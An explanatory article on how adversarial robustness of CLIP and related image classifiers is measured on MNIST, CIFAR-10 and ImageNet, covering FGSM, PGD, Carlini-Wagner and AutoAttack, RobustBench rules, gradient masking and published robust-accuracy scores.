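# Adversarial robustness of CLIP and related models on CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet: what the published scores show

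## How robust accuracy is measured on the three datasets

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into vectors, and its training pulls an image's vector and a text's vector together when the text describes the image. CLIP can therefore classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the caption whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Like other neural image classifiers, CLIP is vulnerable to carefully chosen pixel changes that are too small to notice but can make it choose the wrong caption.

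An adversarial example is an image altered to make a model misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under such an attack. The three datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). A robust accuracy of 45%, for example, means little unless the reader also knows which attack was used, how much it could change each image, and how many images were tested.

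### Zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The model has two networks, an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

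To classify an image *x* among K classes, one writes a short description *t* for each class, runs the descriptions through the text encoder once, and computes

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_k)\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images from the dataset being classified. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million images ResNet-50 was trained on.

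Before converting the similarities to probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. This matters for attacks because the factor changes how confident the model looks, though not which class wins. At the cap, a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 2 in the logits (the raw class scores), which gives the winner odds of about 7.4 to 1 over the runner-up. In the usual test, the attacker alters only the image while the text vectors stay fixed, so the attacker can treat CLIP as an ordinary K-way classifier and use methods from a decade of work on such classifiers.

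### What robust accuracy means, and why every score is an upper bound

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that examples made against one network are often misclassified by another. A change δ to an image *x* with label *y* is adversarial if the classifier C gives *x* + δ a label other than *y*, the pixel values of *x* + δ stay between 0 and 1, and the size of δ stays within a budget ε.

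The ℓ∞ norm defines the size of a perturbation as the largest change to any single value, so an attack may alter every pixel as long as it alters none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm defines it as the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms give numbers on different scales. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms and the ℓ0 norm (the number of altered pixels) because other researchers did, but warned that none of the three tracks human perception perfectly.

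Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. For robust accuracy, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), give the strict definition: the share of images that the model classifies correctly under *every* change within the budget. For N test images,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

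The minimum is 1 if no allowed change flips the label and 0 if any allowed change does. Nobody can compute it for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, which tries a limited number of changes to each image within the allowed budget, and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower but not raise.

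A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an image will make the model misclassify it. These bounds tend to be very loose unless the model was trained with the proof in mind. When a model has both a lower and an upper bound, they can narrow the true value to a small range. For one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Most published models have only the upper bound.

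The unchanged image is within the budget, so an image that the model already gets wrong also counts against robust accuracy, which therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. Some papers report the attack success rate instead. For attacks that aim at any wrong label, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) divides the number of successful attacks on correctly classified images by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy therefore has an attack success rate of 50%, not 60%.

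### One gradient step: FGSM

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient with respect to the image tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

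$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works. If the output were a linear function of the input with weights *w*, the best ℓ∞ change would be ε·sign(*w*), which shifts the output by ε times the ℓ1 norm of *w* (the sum of the absolute weights). That sum grows with the number of input values while ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

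In a made-up example for CLIP, the right class leads the runner-up by 0.02 in cosine similarity, and the gradient of that lead with respect to the image has an ℓ1 norm of 20. A linear estimate of the lead after the best step of size ε, the FGSM step, is 0.02 − 20ε. By that estimate, the label flips once ε exceeds 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a gradient norm of 20 takes an average gradient of only 0.00013 per value. Random noise has far less effect because its changes to the lead mostly cancel. If the gradient is equally large at every value, noise of plus or minus 0.001 per value typically moves the lead about 390 times less than the FGSM step.

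The estimate is only a rough guide. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its linear assumption and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. Still, tiny perturbations are enough in practice. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

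### Many small steps: PGD

If the function bends, it pays to recompute the gradient along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack, meaning an attack with full access to the model's weights. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

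$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and the projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. "PGD-10" in a results table means ten such steps. Some evaluators also restart the attack from several random points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

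Mądry and colleagues' tables show how much a model's score depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for errors. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained on attacked images, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8/255, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. At ε = 0.3, their MNIST model scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Each model stayed the same across these tests, and the stronger attacks gave tighter upper bounds on its robust accuracy.

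They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, for which Croce and Hein list a reported score of 47.04% and measured 44.04% with a much more varied set of attacks. It failed badly for models whose gradients are misleading.

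### The smallest change that works: Carlini-Wagner

PGD fixes the budget and pushes the loss as high as it can. The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label *t*. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes out the ℓ2 version, which in slightly tidied notation is

$$\min_{w}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

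The Z's are the logits. The first term penalises distance from the original image. The second is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ, so a larger κ yields more confident mistakes. Writing the image through the tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant *c* sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the attack finds a good value for it by binary search. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes the attack's strength to that search and to the use of logits in place of the usual softmax loss.

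Carlini and Wagner used this attack and its ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image, so the robust accuracy measured with earlier attacks had been a loose upper bound.

The robust accuracy from a smallest-change attack is the share of images that need a change larger than ε to be misclassified. Many tables, however, give the name of such an attack to a different method. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, ran PGD at a fixed budget with Carlini and Wagner's loss and labelled the result "CW". For CLIP, that loss is the lead from the worked example multiplied by the model's learned factor.

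### AutoAttack

PGD requires a researcher to choose the step size, number of steps and loss function. A researcher testing their own defence can choose badly without noticing. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

- **APGD-CE** is a PGD that sets its own step size, run for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss (the loss that classifiers normally train on). It begins with steps of 2ε and looks back at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
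- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. On a ten-class dataset that covers every wrong class; on ImageNet it covers nine of 999.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the right class and a target class, again for nine targets.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

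The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deserves a closer look, because it deals with a fault to which CLIP's scaling makes one alert. When a model assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and the computer's rounding can turn it into exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and the model looks robust. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without altering a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore divide one difference of logits by another:

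$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}Z_j(x)\;-\;Z_y(x)}{Z_{(1)}(x)\;-\;Z_{(3)}(x)},$$

where the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. Any constant factor cancels. (The targeted version uses a slightly different denominator.) On one CIFAR-10 model, whose original paper had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, APGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images standing and targeted APGD-DLR left none. This is gradient masking at its plainest: the model had no robustness within that budget, and only the choice of loss hid the fact.

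The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that its predecessors failed to break. A small demonstration on the web page of the RobustBench software lets one follow the arithmetic. Croce and colleagues take 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. A plain PGD attack at 8/255 gives a robust accuracy of 58%. APGD-CE instead breaks 19 of the 46 and leaves 27, or 54%. APGD-DLR breaks one more, for 52%. (The same model's official score over the test set is 59.53%, which says something about samples of 50.)

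Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack set on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points. AutoAttack became the common standard because of these results. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. An attack designed for a particular defence can reduce its robust accuracy further.

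### What the attacker has access to

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are all white-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights. Real attackers often lack that access, so robustness can also be tested in two weaker settings. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images against a substitute model and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and uses the outputs to refine them. These outputs may be full class probabilities or just the top label.

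These settings give very different numbers for the same network. Dong and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-56, with 92.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. A white-box iterative attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, while the same method used as a transfer attack left 70.3%. A query attack that estimates gradients from the class probabilities also reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so the 70.3% reflected a poor match between the substitute and target models rather than robustness in the network. Query attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. Against a defence that injects random noise into the model, the same query attack left 79.7% accuracy, while the white-box attack left 23.5%.

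Black-box attacks usually give looser bounds on robust accuracy. When an attack that doesn't use gradients lowers accuracy more than those that do, evaluators take it as a sign that the model's gradients are misleading. This happens often on MNIST, where Square Attack was the most effective of the four attacks in AutoAttack on the models that Croce and Hein tested.

### The datasets and their budgets

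| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Test images | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 10,000 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| ImageNet | colour photographs | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 after cropping | 1,000 | 50,000 (validation set) | 4/255 (0.016) |

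The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, at more than 76 of the 255 brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily after changes of about that size. The budget could not go much higher, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, or half the brightness range, can turn any image uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues noted this limit and used it to dismiss an earlier paper's claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Croce and colleagues describe the far smaller budgets conventionally used for photographs as levels at which the true label should stay the same.

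Papers on CLIP often apply budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 to every dataset instead of the usual budget for each. On CIFAR-10, 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255, and on MNIST, 4/255 is about a nineteenth of the usual 0.3. The resulting scores can rank CLIP variants against each other, but comparing them with scores at the usual budgets makes CLIP look more robust than it is.

Attacks are slow, so many evaluators use a sample of the test images, especially on ImageNet. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, as did Dong and colleagues, and the RobustBench software page gives an example run with 5,000. For a score near 50%, sampling error alone is roughly ±3 percentage points at 1,000 images (95% interval) and ±1.4 at 5,000. Sampling error can therefore account for a difference of a point or two between papers, even without differences in protocol. *RoBIC* (2021) repeats a common claim in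 the field that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images.

### RobustBench

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, consists of a public leaderboard and a library of downloadable models. For ℓ∞ attacks, it limits perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 4/255 on ImageNet. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, did not set up an MNIST leaderboard.

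To enter, a model needs a public paper and a copy of its weights for the maintainers. They may list a model temporarily without weights if its authors have run AutoAttack, but they mark the score as unverified. The rules also shut out classifiers of these kinds:

- **Models with zero gradients almost everywhere**, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels. Gradient attacks get nothing to work with, and attacks without gradients are weaker substitutes.
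- **Models with random components.** The answer can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy itself needs a new definition, and the noise blunts standard attacks.
- **Models that run an optimisation loop for each image.** Computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues exclude defences of these kinds because, in their view, they mostly make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, except for methods that come with a provable guarantee. Earlier evidence supports this view of randomised defences in particular. When Croce and Hein attacked them, the score fell more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine tests. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard therefore leaves out whole families of defences, and they say they will relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test.

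AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules. One CIFAR-10 entry had a published score of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. Since that case, the software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The maintainers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lower score when one succeeds.

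The CIFAR-10 table in RobustBench's software ends with one normally trained network, at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, so *VanillaBench* slightly overstates its objection that RobustBench offers no ordinary models for comparison. None of the three exclusions applies to an unmodified zero-shot CLIP classifier, but the last one rules out a defence that optimises the image or the prompt afresh for every input. The robust accuracy of such a defence has to come from an attack chosen by its developers or their critics.

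## Standard attacks on unmodified CLIP: ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Stanislav Fort published code that attacked CLIP on CIFAR-10 about a week after OpenAI announced the model in January 2021. Given the ten class names as descriptions, CLIP classified 87.37% of the clean test images correctly with no training on the dataset. For each attack, Fort picked a wrong class and changed the pixels step by step to lower the cross-entropy loss for that class. Although he chose the learning rate (0.1) at random, CLIP usually gave the wrong class a probability above 90% within 100 gradient steps.

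In zero-shot classification, unlike ordinary classification, an experimenter can change the class names after the attack. Fort made adversarial images against one list of names ("cat", "dog", "automobile") and found that the attacks still worked when CLIP classified the images with a list of near-synonyms ("kitty", "hound", "car"). When he altered an airplane image so that CLIP classified it as "frog", CLIP classified it as "toad" with the second list. Attacks carried over much less to long, indirect descriptions, although an airplane altered to be classified as "deer" did match "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers".

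Fort took this as evidence that the model associates the altered image with the broad concept, and that the attack does not depend on a quirk of one label. Simple geometry can explain the synonym results. The attack pushes the image's vector towards the text vector for "frog", and if the vector for "toad" is close by, the image ends up near both. Rewording the labels is therefore a poor defence. Fort's post shows individual images but gives no perturbation budget or test-set success rate, so it cannot be used to calculate robust accuracy.

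### The RoZ benchmark: ten attacks on six encoders

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) measured robust accuracy systematically. Its benchmark, RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), also covers corrupted images and misleading text written into images, and CLIP did worse than ordinary classifiers on these too. The pixel attacks used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 8/255 on both.

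Wang, Jia and colleagues tested six of the image encoders that OpenAI released. Four are ResNets, a family of convolutional networks: ResNet50, ResNet101 and two enlarged versions, ResNet50x4 and ResNet50x16. The other two are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches before processing it. The patches are 32 pixels wide in ViT-B/32 and 16 pixels wide in ViT-B/16. ResNet50, ResNet101 and both transformers each have a counterpart with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet labels in the usual way. They call these counterparts the standard models.

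Four of the ten attacks are white-box attacks, namely FGSM, BIM, MIM and DeepFool. BIM (the basic iterative method) repeats FGSM in smaller steps and amounts to PGD without the random starting point. MIM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the image, estimates where the nearest boundary with another class lies, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes.

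Four more are transfer attacks, which run FGSM, BIM, MIM or DIM with a ResNet-152 as the substitute model. DIM varies the image at random between steps so that the perturbation depends less on the substitute. The last two, NES and SPSA, are query attacks that estimate the gradient by trying small random changes to the image.

Wang, Jia and colleagues ran every attack in two ways. In one, they fixed the budget at 8/255, limited most attacks to 12 iterations, and recorded accuracy. In the other, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label and recorded the median size. The table gives the accuracies for ViT-B/16 in per cent.

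| Attack | Attacker's access | ImageNet: CLIP | ImageNet: standard model | CIFAR-10: CLIP | CIFAR-10: standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | 6.7 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepFool | white-box | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | white-box | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 91.1 |
| MIM | white-box | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 91.2 |
| FGSM | transfer | 62.7 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| BIM | transfer | 64.6 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
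| MIM | transfer | 62.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| DIM | transfer | 62.7 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 93.9 |
| NES | query | 42.8 | 75.5 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| SPSA | query | 43.5 | 75.6 | 63.5 | 83.8 |

Both networks fail completely or almost completely on ImageNet when the attacker has the weights and takes more than one step. CLIP scores lower in every row, and Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that it is less robust than the standard models.

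Part of that gap comes from clean accuracy. The standard ViT-B/16 classifies 84.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while CLIP's version classifies 66.9% or 68.4% (RoZ reports both figures in different tables). Under transferred FGSM, CLIP keeps 92 to 94% of its clean accuracy and the standard model keeps 94%, so the 16-point difference is almost entirely due to clean accuracy. Under NES, CLIP keeps about 63% of its clean accuracy and the standard model keeps 90%, so clean accuracy explains only part of the difference.

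The query and transfer scores are loose upper bounds on both models' robustness. The query attack is short, with only 12 estimated gradient steps. The transfer attack uses a ResNet-152, which is a natural substitute for another ImageNet classifier but a strange choice against CLIP. OpenAI has published CLIP's weights, so a real attacker could make the images on CLIP itself.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also compare models by their average accuracy over the attacks. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the ten scores average 34.6% for CLIP and 49.0% for the standard model. Neither average is a robust accuracy, because robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the ten scores, which is 0% for CLIP and 0.5% for the standard model.

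Better prompts did not improve CLIP's robustness. The CLIP results above already average 80 hand-written prompts per class. Wang, Jia and colleagues also built CLIP-Auto, which searches for prompts that lower the classification loss on ImageNet's training images. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, CLIP-Auto scored 0% under BIM and 40.3% under NES. This makes sense because the attack works through the image encoder, which a new prompt doesn't change.

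### Perturbations smaller than one grey level

The median perturbations are more informative about CLIP than its column of zeros. With BIM, half of the ImageNet images needed a change of about 0.001 or less to fool CLIP's ViT-B/16, compared with 0.004 for the standard model. DeepFool gives nearly the same medians, 0.0009 and 0.004. For CLIP's ResNet50, DeepFool's median is 0.0002.

Brightness levels in an 8-bit image file are 1/255, or 0.0039, apart. Saving an altered image in such a file rounds each value to the nearest level, which erases any change smaller than half that spacing (0.002) if the original values were whole levels. The typical smallest attack on CLIP therefore works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

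Rounding the input is still no real protection, because the attacker can make changes of one whole level, as Carlini and Wagner did, and one level is about four times the median.

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by about 30 times the median that BIM needs. All six CLIP encoders score 0% under BIM at that budget on both datasets, so the test cannot rank them. This is one good reason for the small budgets in the CLIP literature, although even 1/255 is more than BIM typically needs here. To rank unmodified encoders, an evaluator would do better to report the smallest successful perturbations, or to use a budget of a fraction of a grey level and state that saving the image would erase such perturbations.

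Attackers without the weights need much larger changes. The NES attack needs a median change of 0.011 on CLIP's ViT-B/16, close to three grey levels, and 0.095 on the standard model. Adversarial images made on the ResNet-152 need a median change of about 0.15 or more to fool CLIP, which anyone would notice.

### Is CLIP really weaker than ordinary classifiers?

ViT-B/16 is an unusually bad case for CLIP. The next table gives the accuracy of all six CLIP encoders at 8/255, in per cent, with the standard counterpart's accuracy in parentheses where one exists.

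| Encoder | ImageNet, BIM | ImageNet, transferred MIM | ImageNet, NES | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM | CIFAR-10, transferred MIM | CIFAR-10, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 (0.1) | 52.3 (47.9) | 30.5 (57.9) | 35.3 (34.6) | 0 (0) | 60.0 (36.0) | 17.7 (1.1) |
| ResNet101 | 0 (0) | 54.8 (44.5) | 36.2 (57.5) | 45.7 (43.1) | 0 (0) | 69.4 (45.9) | 33.9 (3.0) |
| ViT-B/32 | 0 (2.1) | 61.1 (76.5) | 41.0 (72.0) | 26.8 (37.6) | 0 (0.8) | 83.9 (94.1) | 61.1 (87.3) |
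| ViT-B/16 | 0 (0.7) | 62.6 (79.3) | 42.8 (75.5) | 30.2 (91.3) | 0 (91.1) | 85.2 (94.3) | 62.8 (83.9) |
| ResNet50x4 | 0 | 56.5 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 0 | 62.7 | 34.9 |
| ResNet50x16 | 0 | 61.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 0 | 68.8 | 31.4 |

Wang, Jia and colleagues write that CLIP is more vulnerable than the standard models to transfer and query attacks on CIFAR-10. This is true of the transformers, but both CLIP ResNets are much less vulnerable than their standard counterparts. Under NES, for example, CLIP's ResNet50 keeps 17.7% accuracy, while its counterpart keeps 1.1%.

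CLIP's ResNets also do better than the standard ResNet50 and ResNet101 under transferred MIM on ImageNet, although their clean accuracy is about 14 to 16 points lower. This is probably because the attacker made the images on a ResNet-152, a larger relative of the standard models, and adversarial examples tend to transfer best between similar networks. The result is therefore not good evidence that CLIP is more robust.

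In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the models differ in how their final classifier was made as well as in how the network was trained, and the scores cannot be used to separate the two effects. A standard ImageNet model has no output for "deer" or "truck" as CIFAR-10 defines them, so Wang, Jia and colleagues used linear probes, which keep the trained network fixed and fit one new layer of weights on top of its features, using labelled images from the target dataset. CLIP's last layer consists of text vectors and was not fitted to labelled CIFAR-10 images.

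DeepFool's median perturbation sizes suggest that a model's familiarity with the dataset affects its robustness. On ImageNet, the median perturbation needed to fool the standard ResNet50 is ten times CLIP's (0.0020 against 0.0002), but on CIFAR-10 it is half CLIP's (0.0001 against 0.0002). ResNet101 shows the same reversal. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the larger gap on ImageNet to the standard models having been trained on that distribution. ViT-B/32 fits this explanation less well, since the standard model's median is five to six times CLIP's on both datasets.

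They also point out that CLIP's training included no adversarial examples. That helps explain the zeros under white-box attack, but not a gap between CLIP and the standard models, because ordinary ImageNet training doesn't include adversarial examples either.

### How to recognise gradient masking

On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 keeps 91.3% accuracy under FGSM, 91.1% under BIM and 91.2% under MIM at a budget of 8/255, where the iterated attacks reduce other undefended networks to zero. But DeepFool reduces the ViT's accuracy to 0%, and half of the images needed a change of 0.0026 or less, about a twelfth of the budget. The model's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore 0%, and the other three white-box attacks missed adversarial examples that exist within that budget.

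This is what gradient masking looks like from outside. Even without the DeepFool result, a careful reader could have caught it from the rest of the table:

- Twelve steps of BIM lower accuracy by only 0.2 points more than the single step of FGSM. For the standard ViT-B/32, iterating takes accuracy from 37.6% to 0.8%.
- NES, which sees only output probabilities, brings accuracy down to 83.9%, further than FGSM, BIM or MIM do with full access to the weights.
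- The same architecture scores 0.7% under BIM on ImageNet. A new linear layer on top of a fixed network is unlikely to make it robust.

DeepFool probably succeeded because it uses differences between class scores. FGSM, BIM and MIM normally use the cross-entropy loss, and a linear probe with large weights could make the model so confident that this loss's gradient vanishes. If dividing all the logits by a constant and rerunning BIM made accuracy collapse, that would confirm the explanation. An error in the attack code could produce similar numbers, though, and RoZ gives a smallest-perturbation figure for this model only for DeepFool.

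Another way to check an attack is to increase the perturbation budget. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the image altogether. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is failing to find perturbations that would fool the model.

The masked scores also distort the averages. Over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 averages 81.8% and CLIP 50.0%. The three failed white-box attacks account for 24 points of this 32-point gap.

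A single large step can also mask a model's vulnerability. CLIP's ResNet50x16 keeps 62.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255 but 0% under BIM. FGSM's median perturbation size for this model is 0.001, so a short step along the gradient was enough to fool it on half of the images. The full 8/255 step in the same direction overshoots, and the model classifies many of those images correctly again.

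### From PGD-10 to AutoAttack

Twelve iterations of BIM are enough to reduce CLIP's score to zero at 8/255. At the smaller budgets common in CLIP research, the score depends heavily on the strength of the attack. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unmodified CLIP as the baseline for PMG-AFT, a method of training CLIP further on attacked images. They used the ViT-B/32 encoder, 16 datasets and a budget of 1/255.

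CLIP's accuracy over the 16 datasets averaged 17.38% under PGD-10 and 1.74% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet it was 6.09% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 42.18% and 8.98%. The most extreme case is PCAM, a set of medical images on which CLIP's clean accuracy is 53.40%. PGD-10 reduced it only to 51.61%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0.16%. Nearly all of CLIP's apparent robustness under PGD-10 came from the weakness of that attack, so the PGD-10 scores alone could give the false impression that CLIP has modest natural robustness and that some datasets are fairly safe.

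*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists much lower scores for the same encoder at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, CLIP scores 2.42% under PGD with 100 steps, 0.36% under a Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.01% under AutoAttack. These baselines come from the paper on TGA-ZSR, another fine-tuning method.

*CLIPure* (2025) presents a test-time defence and includes undefended CLIP for comparison. Its tests used the usual RobustBench budgets, 1,000 images per dataset, and AutoAttack's untargeted and targeted APGD attacks with 100 iterations. Undefended CLIP scored 0.0% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

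| Source | Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | none | – | 89.52 | 61.99 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 42.18 | 6.09 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 8.98 | 0.00 |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | none | – | 88.06 | – |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | PGD-100 | 1/255 | 2.42 | – |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | Carlini-Wagner | 1/255 | 0.36 | – |
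| Naghavian and Tavassolipour | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 0.01 | – |
| *CLIPure* | none | – | 95.2 | 74.9 |
| *CLIPure* | two AutoAttack components | 8/255 (CIFAR-10), 4/255 (ImageNet) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The higher clean accuracies in *CLIPure* suggest a larger encoder than ViT-B/32, but that encoder did no better under attack. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also reports 0.00% accuracy for unmodified CLIP on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and 4.09% on CIFAR-10.

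Unlike the ImageNet results, the CIFAR-10 results disagree with one another. AutoAttack has fixed settings, yet with the same encoder and budget it left 8.98% robust accuracy in one paper and 0.01% in another. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference. Every CIFAR-10 robust accuracy reported by Wang, Zhang and colleagues corresponds to a whole number of images out of 512, which suggests a sample of that size, and the margin of error for a score near 9% would then be about 2.5 points. Since an attack can only overestimate robustness, the lower score is the better estimate if both tests allowed the same changes to the same kind of input. Unmodified CLIP has effectively no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255.

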